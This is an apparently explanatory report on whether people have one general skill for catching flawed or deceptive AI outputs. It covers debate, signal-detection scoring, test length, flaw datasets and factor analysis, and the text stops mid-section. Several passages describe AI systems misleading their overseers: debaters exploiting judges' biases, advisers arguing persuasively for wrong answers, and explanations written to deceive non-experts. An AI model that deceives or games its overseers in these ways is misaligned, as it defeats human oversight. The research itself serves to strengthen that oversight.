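# Is there a general skill for overseeing AI outputs?

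## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An overseer is a person who checks an AI system's output and decides whether to accept it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), oversight means "the monitoring, guidance, and control of AI systems", and it matters during training, evaluation and deployment. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgement is critical at all three stages and that researchers have studied it remarkably little. One weakness they list is that people struggle to verify work beyond their own expertise.

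Skill at overseeing AI is the ability to tell flawed or deceptive outputs from sound ones. Oversight tasks vary so much that it is hard to guess from the tasks alone whether this is one ability or several.

### What an overseer does

Errors in code often appear only in cases that nobody tested. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 Python programmers a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs on its own, and planted errors in some of its work. In one task, the agent's program was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract any refunds. It ignored the refunds but still passed the automatic checks. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the error. An overseer had to read the code closely, or think to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero.

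A mathematical proof can look careful but fail at a crucial step. Expert referees graded 39 AI-written solutions to ten unpublished research problems for *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), by Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues. The solutions tended to give great detail on routine parts and too little on the hardest ones, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that does not contain the claimed result. AI developers can misjudge such proofs too. OpenAI reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it initially thought its model's proof for one problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians looked at it.

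An overseer who checks persuasive writing can be persuaded by it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions in physics, probability and logic, then discussed some of them with an AI adviser that had been instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants never learned the correct answers, an adviser that was wrong every time still persuaded them 48% of the time. The overseer also needs to check the facts in a persuasive text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) assessed 466,769 claims that AI models made while arguing about politics, and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

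Factual claims outside any argument are the plainest case. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from public broadcasters in 18 countries checked four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. A fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, according to an account of the study by the German broadcaster DW. DW's journalists caught one answer that still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor. To catch that error, a person needs to know who governs Germany or look it up.

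Would a programmer who thinks to test how code handles a refund also notice that a fluent argument establishes nothing? People who staff oversight teams have to assume an answer, usually without saying so.

### Where the question comes from

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, first asked this question in roughly this form in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They were writing about debate, a proposed method for training AI in which two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that judges can follow arguments they could never have come up with. But a weak judge might reward whatever sounds right, and the debaters would then learn to exploit the judge's biases. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would work with judges above some level of ability and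 make matters worse with judges below it. They called this only an intuition, but if it is right, differences in people's ability to judge matter a great deal.

They listed seven questions about judges for social scientists to study. Two concern this report's subject: whether anyone can tell good judges from bad ones, and "Does judge ability generalize across domains?" A judge in their sense is an overseer who compares two arguments instead of accepting or refusing one output. They expected most of their questions to apply to other ways of learning from human verdicts too.

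To score a judge, an experimenter must know the right answers. But where the right answers are available, developers can train the AI on them directly and have much less need of a judge. Judges matter most where the right answers are unavailable, so nobody can score them there. Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. The results are useful only if the judge's skill generalises from these questions to ones nobody can check. They argued that if a judge's ability fails to generalise even from one checkable domain to another, there is little reason to trust it on new arguments from highly capable AI.

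It would be a bad sign if skill at overseeing AI outputs did not carry over between code and persuasion. Finding that it did would be encouraging but weaker evidence, because outputs that nobody can check may differ from all the checkable ones in some way that matters, and no experiment on checkable outputs can rule that out.

Irving and Askell also stressed that "judge ability is not the same as knowledge". They accepted that expertise often doesn't transfer between fields, but suggested that the ability to evaluate an argument might. Their own trials, which they did not offer as data, had mixed results. In a debate on how fast quantum computers can solve a search problem, a judge without expertise in the field asked questions throughout. The honest debater eventually showed that the dishonest debater's method broke a rule about probabilities that anyone could look up on Wikipedia, and every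 judge who saw the transcript picked the honest side. In an earlier debate on theoretical computer science, the layperson believed the dishonest debater because of a misunderstanding about what the question was.

So evaluating an argument requires some minimum knowledge, and that minimum probably differs by type of task. It looks substantial for code. Dissanayake and colleagues found that Python beginners fixed 17% of the planted errors that the automatic checks had missed, intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

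The hopeful part of the 2019 paper is an analogy with forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateurs, the "superforecasters", who for years predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Irving and Askell wondered whether a similar research programme could find, train or assemble "superjudges". The analogy is weak in one respect, because forecasters can be scored once events happen, but people judging uncheckable outputs may never be. The idea has lasted despite this. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a pair of experiments on people overseeing an AI system that is usually right, was done partly to learn from the methods of the most successful judges and train models to imitate them.

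The questions also shape public research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* agenda describes its problems on human error as inspired by Irving and Askell. It is part of *The Alignment Project*, an institute fund that gave more than £27 million to over 60 alignment projects of all kinds in its first round and has since closed to applications. The agenda covers pooling several raters' verdicts, discussion before rating, time to reflect, and help from weaker AI models. It does not directly address whether a person's ability generalises across domains. The nearest item is a proposal to give less weight to raters who are poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is a poor guide to how often they are right. This proposal depends on whether ability generalises, because a rater's record on old questions justifies a lower weight on new ones only if the weakness carries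 over.

### Correlation, reliability, factors and transfer

Suppose four people each look for 20 planted errors in every task type, and all four raise equally few false alarms on sound outputs. These invented scores show how many errors each person catches.

| | Code | Mathematics | Persuasion | Factual claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 17 | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Ben | 14 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| Carla | 9 | 10 | 15 | 17 |
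| Dev | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

Correlation is the degree to which two sets of scores rise and fall together across people. Code and mathematics correlate strongly here because people who do well at one also do well at the other. The same is true of persuasion and factual claims. The correlation between code and persuasion is close to zero, so Ana's excellent code score doesn't help predict how well Ana will do with persuasive writing.

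A latent factor is a dimension that researchers don't measure directly but infer because it would explain the correlations they see. Two factors would explain the correlations in this table, one behind code and mathematics and the other behind persuasion and factual claims. (Four people are far too few to establish anything, and the proper statistics come later.) The correlations alone don't identify what a factor represents. If all four columns rose and fell together, the cause might be sharp reasoning or patience. In the programming study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, and one participant explained that the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. A factor that reflected effort could predict test scores well but fail to predict performance on the job, where the incentives are different.

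Reliability is the share of the variation in test scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. The same study shows how little a short test can reveal. Each programmer met two planted errors that the automatic checks had missed. Sixteen people caught one and missed the other, and the published totals imply that six caught both and thirteen missed both, with one person's second result missing. If all of them had been equally skilled, with the average chance of success in each round, luck alone would have produced nearly the same result, with about five catching both, eighteen catching one and twelve catching neither. This calculation is rough because some tasks were much harder than others. The link with Python proficiency suggests that real differences existed, but two errors per person could hardly show them.

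Low reliability also hides correlations. A person's luck on one test does not carry over to the next, so an unreliable test correlates weakly with everything, even a second test of the same skill. If a manager finds no relation between applicants' code and persuasion scores, the two skills may be separate, or the tests may have been too short to be reliable.

Transfer means that skill on one type of task carries over to another. It can refer to a correlation, where people who are good at checking code also tend to be good at checking mathematics, or to a training effect, where practice at checking code makes people better at checking mathematics. A correlation is enough for hiring, but planning a training course requires evidence of a training effect, which only a training experiment can provide.

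### Four possible answers

There may be one general factor. Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev would then rank in roughly the same order in every column of the table. The manager could hire using a single good test, written for whichever task type makes planted errors easiest to produce and score, probably code, and assign the top scorers to any task type. Of the possible answers, this one would also give the manager the most reason to trust top scorers with outputs that nobody can score. That reason is weaker if the factor accounts for only a small part of the differences between people, because the best code checker will then often be the wrong person to check persuasion.

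If there are a few group factors, the scores would look something like the current table. Ana should then check code and mathematics, Carla should check persuasion and factual claims, and the manager needs one test for each group. But nobody knows the groups in advance, and the names of the task types may be a poor guide to them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with information. One model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, so overseeing persuasion is partly fact-checking. The referees of AI proofs also had citations to look up. Perhaps checking sources is one skill and checking reasoning is another, and all four task types use both.

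If the skills are separate, a person's standing in code is stable but doesn't predict their standing in the other three columns. Applicants then have to take a test in every kind of work they will check, and the team needs a new test whenever the AI system starts on a new kind of work. General experience as an "AI evaluator" would be of little use. The programmers provide weak evidence for this, since their Python proficiency was related to catching errors but their experience with AI agents had no detectable relation to it. That is only one study of one task type. If the skills are separate, a manager would also have no basis for estimating how well someone checks outputs without known answers.

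Or people may have few lasting differences in how well they oversee AI outputs. They could all be equally bad at it. Selection tests would then waste money that should go to improving working conditions. Conditions can matter. When Jones and colleagues told participants the right answer after each conversation, 21% followed an always-wrong adviser, compared with 48% without feedback. The programmers fixed 28% of hidden errors in their first round and 51% in their second, after they had seen their results, though some of that gain may come from practice. The task mattered even more. They fixed the billing error 75% of the time and the error in another task 8% of the time.

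If a manager tests each applicant once on each type of task and the scores don't correlate across types, the applicants may have separate skills for each type, or there may be no stable differences between them. A second code-checking test a few weeks later would distinguish these possibilities. If code checking is a separate skill, the people who did well the first time will mostly do well again. If the ranking changes substantially, either the original differences were luck or the tests were too short to detect real ones, and only a longer test can show which.

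## Measuring how well one person catches flawed outputs

To measure how well someone oversees one type of task, an experimenter collects outputs with known flaws, mixes them with sound ones, asks the person to accept or flag each, and scores the verdicts. Calculating the score is easy, but getting enough items and deciding what counts as a flaw are harder.

### Scoring the verdicts

The test needs sound outputs as well as flawed ones, because an overseer who flags everything catches every flaw. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls testing people on only one kind of item "a surprisingly common mistake". Signal detection theory is psychology's standard framework for scoring decisions like these. The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the overseer flags.

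Suppose two overseers each check 40 flawed and 40 sound outputs.

| | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Overseer B | 26 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 75% | 1.42 | 0.33 |

The theory assumes that each output arouses some suspicion in the overseer, who flags the output if the suspicion passes a threshold. Flawed outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but suspicion varies within each group, and some sound outputs arouse more than some flawed ones. Discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between the average suspicion for flawed outputs and for sound ones, measured in standard deviations. An overseer who cannot tell flawed from sound has a d′ of 0. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means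 the overseer flags readily, and a positive c means the overseer accepts readily.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 90% gives 1.28, 65% gives 0.385 and 15% gives −1.036. So A's d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28, and B's is 0.385 + 1.036 = 1.42.

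On these figures, B is better than A at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, although a manager who counted only catches would hire A, who caught ten more flaws. If B objected as readily as A, raising false alarms on half the sound outputs, the theory predicts that B would catch about 92% of the flaws, compared with A's 90%.

B also has the higher share of correct verdicts here, but that share isn't a safe substitute for d′. Wixted describes two people taking a memory test, one with 84% correct answers and the other with 74%. Both have a d′ of about 2, but the second person says "yes" much more readily.

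Discrimination and bias need different remedies. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, so remedies meant to improve discrimination would not work. Radiologists who disagreed about X-rays were found to differ partly in bias, so they were instructed to read every image with a low threshold for suspicion, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold. A manager can probably get A to object less by asking, but making A better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones is likely to be harder.

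Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using this framework for people who oversee AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task. A test with only flawed outputs would give a high score to an overseer that also rejects most correct ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, observed this pattern when they had five AI models judge restaurant recommendations, each in a correct version and a version with a planted error. The models together caught at least 99% of the errors. But when a recommendation came with a longer account of how carefully the assistant had checked it, some models became more inclined to reject any recommendation, and the worst affected went from rejecting 58% of the correct ones to 96%.

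Anyone comparing values of c across studies should check which verdict counts as "yes". In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative c means people tend to accept the AI's advice, the reverse of the convention here.

The formulas don't work if someone flags all of the flawed items or none of the sound ones, because z of 100% or 0% is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common fix, which is to add 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of items. With this fix, the highest possible d′ is about 2.8 on a test of five flawed and five sound items, and about 4.5 with 40 of each. Tests for different task types should therefore have the same number of items.

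The theory also assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for flawed and sound outputs. Researchers can test whether the spreads are equal from ratings but not from yes-or-no verdicts, so it is better to ask overseers how sure they are, on a scale from "certainly sound" to "certainly flawed". Ratings also allow a second measure of discrimination, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed output gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who rates every flawed output as more suspicious than every sound one.

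### How long the test must be

Suppose a person gives the right verdict 70% of the time in the long run. On a 20-item test, the standard error of that person's score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. The person will score below 60% or above 80% more than one time in five. With 80 items, the standard error is still about 5 points.

Even 80 items each are too few to show whether A or B is better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. The gap in d′ is 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.46. The same verdicts are strong evidence that A is more inclined to object, because the gap in c is about four times its standard error.

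A test's reliability depends on how much people differ as well as on its length. If average accuracy is 70% and people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, a 20-item test has a reliability of about 0.5. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens when the test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the present reliability. If a 20-item test has a reliability of 0.5, lengthening it to 40 items raises that to 0.67, 80 items to 0.80, and 180 items to 0.90. To estimate r, an experimenter can split a test into two halves, correlate people's scores on the halves, and apply the formula to that correlation with k = 2. Reliability matters even more when researchers compare task types, because they can only partly correct the correlations for unreliability.

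The formula assumes that the added items resemble the old ones and that people stay equally attentive, but people get tired. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave each programmer only ten items because attention dropped after that in their pilot. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people judged news texts; their accuracy declined after about 30 items, and they increasingly answered "fake". Fatigue may therefore change people's bias as well as their accuracy.

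A good test therefore takes several sittings. Kaufman and Murali's programmers spent an average of 133.5 seconds per item, so 80 items would take about three hours for code alone. Harder material takes far longer. Clinicians checking AI answers to medical exam questions for a dataset described below reported a median of 29 minutes per question, so 80 questions would take about 39 hours.

### Finding items for four task types

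Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) published *FindTheFlaws*, five datasets of sound and flawed solutions with expert notes on the flaws. They built the datasets to test methods of overseeing AI, but the items also roughly fit the four task types.

| Task type | Dataset | Size | Source of the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Python650 | 648 programming problems, about half with flawed solutions | GPT-4 introduced a bug, and test cases confirmed it |
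| Mathematics | Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions in mathematics and related fields | GPT-4 corrupted an expert's solution, and the researchers checked the result |
| Persuasion | CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | AI models argued for both answers to each question |
| Persuasion | GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 science questions with usable labels | GPT-4 drafted deceptive explanations, and experts made most of them subtler |
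| Factual claims | Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical answers, 222 with labels considered reliable | GPT-4's own mistakes |

Persuasion is the hardest type to score because the quality of an argument doesn't always match the truth of its conclusion. One solution is to use questions with known answers and count an argument as flawed if it supports a wrong answer. The deceptive explanations in GPQA Diamond Plus work this way. Their expert editors aimed to fool non-experts, even those with time to search the internet.

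CELS allows a finer standard. Two specialists, or three for the legal questions, reviewed every sentence and marked any that seemed illogical, untrue, or true but misleading. A sentence counts as flawed if at least two reviewers objected. Exactly one reviewer objected to 18% of the 4,843 sentences, and Recchia and colleagues left these out of their scoring. This makes the test cleaner but easier than real oversight, where people also have to judge the doubtful sentences. Because the labels rest partly on agreement between experts, some may be wrong.

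A persuasion test should probably measure both whether the overseer rejects the wrong conclusion and whether they notice the misleading sentence, and report the two separately. An overseer may reject the conclusion because of what they already know, without noticing the misleading sentence. For political arguments with no correct conclusion, an experimenter can score whether the overseer caught false claims and steps that don't follow, but not whether readers should have found the argument convincing, because that question has no correct answer.

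The tests also need comparable difficulty. In the FindTheFlaws baselines, programmers flagged 98% of the flawed Python programs and wrongly rejected about 1% of the sound ones, so that test would barely distinguish one expert from another. Clinicians flagged only 44% of the flawed medical answers and wrongly rejected about 8% of the sound ones. This difference may lie in the items rather than in how well programmers and clinicians oversee. An experimenter can compare each person's standing across task types, relative to others who took the same tests. Everyone should get the same items, because items vary widely in difficulty. For one function in Kaufman and Murali's study, 92% of programmers who saw a correct description of its behaviour accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw an incorrect one rejected it.

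Subject knowledge also complicates measurement, because someone careful and sceptical may still fail the medical items for lack of medical training. Chen and colleagues avoided this by always showing the review that exposed the error. Supplying the evidence comes closer to measuring skill at checking, but it leaves out knowledge that the job may require. A manager hiring for one medical project should therefore use a test that requires medical knowledge, while a researcher asking whether one skill underlies all four task types should supply as much of the necessary knowledge as possible.

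FindTheFlaws also has practical limits as a hiring test. Its items are public, and the leading models of early 2025 matched or beat the human baselines on most of its datasets, so an unsupervised applicant could use an AI model to answer them.

### Planted and natural errors

An experimenter who plants errors knows where they are, but also decides how hard they are to find and may choose the kinds that are easiest to invent. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewing systems. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test made only of inserted mistakes would not have revealed this weakness. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and it is unknown how closely the planted errors resemble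 those in real papers.

The same doubt applies to the mathematics items in FindTheFlaws, which GPT-4 made by corrupting a step in a good solution. The AI-written proofs that Abouzaid and colleagues collected tended to go wrong by becoming vague at the hardest point. An overseer who is good at finding altered steps may not be good at noticing when a step is missing.

Natural errors avoid this problem, but someone has to establish that they are errors. For 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of the two clinicians who checked the answer chose the one in the official key. The clinicians or the key may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ. Recchia and colleagues sensibly marked those questions as unreliable, but this probably removes many of the hardest cases. They also acknowledge that the flaws they tested people on may differ from those in deceptive models' outputs.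 A good test would use mostly planted errors and some natural ones, to see whether the same people do well on both.

### Sensing a flaw and locating it

Overseer A flagged half of the sound outputs, so A must often have seen flaws that weren't there. In some of A's 36 hits, A may also have objected to a harmless line and missed the real flaw. Asking overseers to say what is wrong with each output they flag shows which hits were lucky.

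People can score much higher at flagging flawed outputs than at explaining the flaws. In one FindTheFlaws task, programmers judged arguments about whether a program worked. They flagged 92% of the arguments that reached the wrong verdict, but their explanations matched the reference account of the problem in only 60% of cases. When an argument reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, their explanations matched the reference 26% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since experts can describe the same problem differently and an AI model decided whether two descriptions matched.

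It is best to record both the overseer's verdict and the reason for it. The verdicts give d′, and the share of hits with the right reason shows how far to trust it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the AI overseers' catches named the requirement that the recommendation violated, so their high catch rate was genuine despite the false alarms. Whether the verdict or the reason matters more depends on the job. An overseer who passes doubtful outputs to a specialist only needs to sense that something is wrong, but one who has to fix them must find the flaw.

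### Time limits and rare errors

Catching a flaw usually takes longer than missing it. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study spent an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected a wrong description and 97 seconds when they accepted a wrong one. A tight time limit therefore favors people who work fast or know where to look first, while a test without a time limit also favors people who are patient.

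A reviewer's catch rate can depend heavily on how much checking is allowed, and the first few checks may matter most. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed financial drafts with planted defects and could look up a limited number of figures. It caught 32% of the defects with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The study used only 25 defective drafts at each limit, and the reviewer was not a person. A test should allow about as much time as the reviewer would have on the job, and it should be equally generous for each task type.

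Flawed outputs are usually far more common in tests than in real work. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 real outputs are flawed and that A and B perform as they did on the test. A will flag about 520 outputs, of which 45 are flawed. B will flag about 175, of which 32 or 33 are flawed. Someone has to check every flag, and more than nine in ten of A's are false. But A misses only 5 flaws, while B misses 17 or 18. If one missed flaw could cause a disaster, A may be the better choice, at least until someone persuades B to flag outputs more readily.

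However, A and B might perform differently than they did on the test, because people may change their threshold when they expect more or fewer errors. Partway through the medical checking, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician, who checked every question, agreed with the model 69% of the time before being told this and 58% afterward. The other clinicians, as a group, showed no significant change. Everyone taking a test should get the same information about how common errors are. To measure performance when errors are rare, an employer could plant errors in ordinary work, but if one output in 20 is flawed, a person would have to check 800 outputs to see 40 flawed ones.

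### What direct measurements have found

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a test close to this design, using an AI system of the same name that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten qualities, then saw the system's scores and reasons and said how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. After they removed planted errors that nobody could verify from the video, 26 planted errors remained, along with 80 scores that were close to correct.

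The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound scores, and the AUC was 0.77. The 44% depends partly on how large the researchers made the errors, because the experts caught 29% of those that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. One adjudicator, who had seen the AI's comments, set the researchers' standard of truth, but the AUC hardly changed when the researchers used the experts' own earlier ratings instead.

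The experts usually did not act on the errors they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a sound score. An employer who measured only these revisions would have concluded that the experts noticed almost no errors.

Three sets of published rates allow a rough comparison on the scale used for A and B.

| Study | Overseers | Flaws caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
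|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| Recchia and colleagues, medical answers | Clinicians | 44% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.77 |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 Python programmers | 49% | 26% | 0.62 | 0.33 |

The three groups each tended to accept outputs and missed more than half of the flaws. The clinicians discriminated about as well as overseer A but had the opposite bias. These values pool people with different thresholds, which tends to make d′ lower than it is for a typical individual. The value of c for the EduPanel experts also depends on counting only the two lowest agreement ratings as disagreement.

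Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience predicted accuracy. This is weak evidence against a relationship, because each person gave only about ten verdicts, which leaves a standard error of around 15 percentage points on each score. The programmers were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence would not have shown who was good at catching flawed outputs.

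In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed the hidden error in agent-written code in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. This measure counts successful repairs, so a high score could reflect skill at telling flawed code from sound code or a general readiness to rewrite the agent's code. In 34 of the 43 failures, people rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Self-ratings of thoroughness were a little more useful, since people tended to rate themselves as more thorough on the tasks where they caught the error. But people who gave themselves higher ratings overall did not check more than others, so an employer can't use these ratings to compare applicants.

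The researchers also traced where each attempt failed. In 65 of the 71 attempts, people did some checking beyond the required automatic test. In 40 they examined a risk relevant to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the error. They recognised the error in 30 of those 35 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more errors in other ways. In most of the failed attempts, people never produced evidence that could have exposed the error, which suggests that the main difficulty was thinking of what might be wrong. A test that records only the final verdict cannot distinguish a person who never thinks of the right check from one who runs it and misreads the result.

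The order of the tasks may also have mattered. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a program with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect may not be real. If it is, two equally skilled applicants could get quite different scores because they saw the items in a different order.

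## Testing whether scores on different tasks share a common factor

Suppose an experimenter tests a few hundred people on all four task types and calculates each person's d′ on each test. Every test has a reliability of 0.60, which requires about 30 items under the earlier assumptions, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.30.

A correlation of 0.30 between scores on the code and persuasion tests is not much use to a manager, because someone in the top half on one test has only about a 60% chance of being in the top half on the other, compared with 50% by chance. But unreliable tests make skills look less related than they are, so the experimenter first has to work out how strongly the skills themselves correlate.

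### Correcting for unreliability

The psychologist Charles Spearman published the standard correction in 1904. Revelle and Condon, in *Reliability from α to ω* (2019), explain it in a tutorial on reliability:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In the example this is 0.30 / √(0.60 × 0.60), or 0.50. Even if all four tests measured exactly the same skill, they would correlate at only 0.60.

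The correction magnifies sampling error too. With 100 people, the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.30 runs from 0.11 to 0.47. Dividing by 0.60 widens the interval to 0.18 to 0.78, which is consistent with anything from nearly separate skills to nearly the same skill.

The corrected figure will also be too high if the experimenter has underestimated the tests' reliability. The most common estimate, coefficient alpha, tends to be too low when a test mixes several abilities. Zinbarg, Yovel and colleagues warn in *Estimating Generalizability to a Latent Variable* (2006) that this leads to overcorrection. A persuasion test that scores people both on rejecting wrong conclusions and on spotting misleading sentences could be such a mixture. Revelle and Condon also cite a more basic objection from Borsboom and Mellenbergh, who hold that it is an error to use classical reliability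 for this correction at all. Classical theory treats a person's expected score on a test as if it were the skill, and nobody has shown that it is. An experimenter should therefore publish the uncorrected correlations next to the corrected ones.

### One factor and its rivals

In the one-factor model, a person's score on each test is their level on the general factor multiplied by the test's loading, plus a remainder unrelated to the other tests. If scores are measured in standard deviations, the loading is the correlation between the test and the factor. Any two tests then correlate only because both depend on the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72. The textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* compares this pattern of correlations to a multiplication table.

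In the example, the general factor accounts for 30% of the variance in each test, so every loading is √0.30, or about 0.55. Another 30% of the variance comes from lasting skill at that test's task type, and the remaining 40% is chance.

The competing models are unrelated skills, group factors alone, and a bifactor model, in which each score depends on a general factor, a group factor and a remainder. This table shows correlations that each model could produce when every test has a reliability of 0.60. The last column gives the share of the variance captured by the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the four scores that captures the most variance.

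| Model | Code with mathematics | Persuasion with factual claims | Each of the other four pairs | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single skill | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 70% |
| General factor plus a separate skill for each task type (the example) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 47.5% |
| General factor plus two group factors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 47.5% |
| Two group factors only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 40% |
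| Unrelated skills | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

Spearman tested the one-factor model by comparing products of correlations. If there is only one common factor, the code–mathematics correlation times the persuasion–facts correlation should equal the code–persuasion correlation times the mathematics–facts correlation. In the example, both products are 0.09 when there is one common factor. With a general factor plus two group factors, they are 0.25 and 0.04, so one factor cannot explain the correlations.

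### Why a large first component proves little

When p tests all correlate at r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

In the example, a single factor explains (1 + 3 × 0.30) / 4, or 47.5%, of the variance in scores. Four unrelated tests would give 25%, because each test supplies a quarter of the variance. With correlations of 0.30, scores on one test predict only 9% of the variance in another. So it would be misleading to report that a single factor explains almost half of the differences in people's ability to oversee AI.

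The percentage is also weak evidence about which model is right. In the table, it stays at 47.5% when two group factors are added, and it is still 40% when there is no general factor. It depends on the number of tests too. If twenty tests correlated at 0.30, the first component would explain only 33.5% of the variance, though twenty tests would be much stronger evidence of a common factor than four with the same correlation.

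Part of the trouble is that a principal component has to account for all of the variance, including chance and whatever is specific to one test. A factor only has to account for the variance the tests share, which is 30% in the earlier example. In the textbook chapter's example, with six tests and a single true factor, the first component accounts for 52% of the variance and the factor for 45%. When a study reports a large "first factor", it helps to check the correlations between the tests.

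### Choosing between the models

Parallel analysis is a common way to decide how many factors there are. It uses eigenvalues, which here are the components' shares multiplied by the number of tests, so the first eigenvalue in the example is 1.9. An older rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, but it tends to keep too many because chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* describes the better procedure, parallel analysis. The experimenter generates perhaps 100 sets of random numbers with as many people and tests as the real data, calculates the eigenvalues of each set, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the average, or the 95th percentile, of the corresponding random eigenvalues.

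With 100 people and four unrelated tests, the first random eigenvalue averages about 1.2. The example's first eigenvalue, 1.9, is well above that, and its other eigenvalues, all 0.7, are below their random counterparts. But if there are also two group factors, as in the table, the second eigenvalue is 1.1, which is close to what random data produce, so parallel analysis could easily indicate one factor when there are several.

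Different criteria for choosing the number of factors can also give very different answers. For *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), researchers wrote 103 questionnaire items. The eigenvalue-above-1 rule gave eight factors, parallel analysis gave six, and a plot of the eigenvalues levelled off after two. The researchers kept two, which may have been sensible, but an experimenter with this much freedom should commit to a criterion before seeing the data.

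Another approach is to fit each model to the data and compare how closely it reproduces the correlations. *The Dimensionality of the 12-Item General Health Questionnaire (GHQ-12)* did this with answers from 562 people. On a common index where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90, the one-factor model scored 0.754, the model with two correlated factors scored 0.859, and the model with three scored 0.896. One factor clearly wasn't enough, but the three factors correlated with each other at between 0.50 and 0.81, so people who scored high on one tended to score high on the others. There could therefore still be a general factor, even though the one-factor model fit poorly.

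*Dimensionality of the Mental Toughness Questionnaire (MTQ48)* reports that a bifactor model fitted better than group factors alone. However, a bifactor model has more adjustable parameters, so it would often fit somewhat better even if the general factor were unimportant. The study also measured how much the general factor contributed to people's total scores, which is more useful to know.

### How much of the total score is general

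The usual measure is omega hierarchical (ωh), the share of the variance in people's total scores that comes from the general factor:

ωh = (sum of the loadings on the general factor)² / variance of the total score

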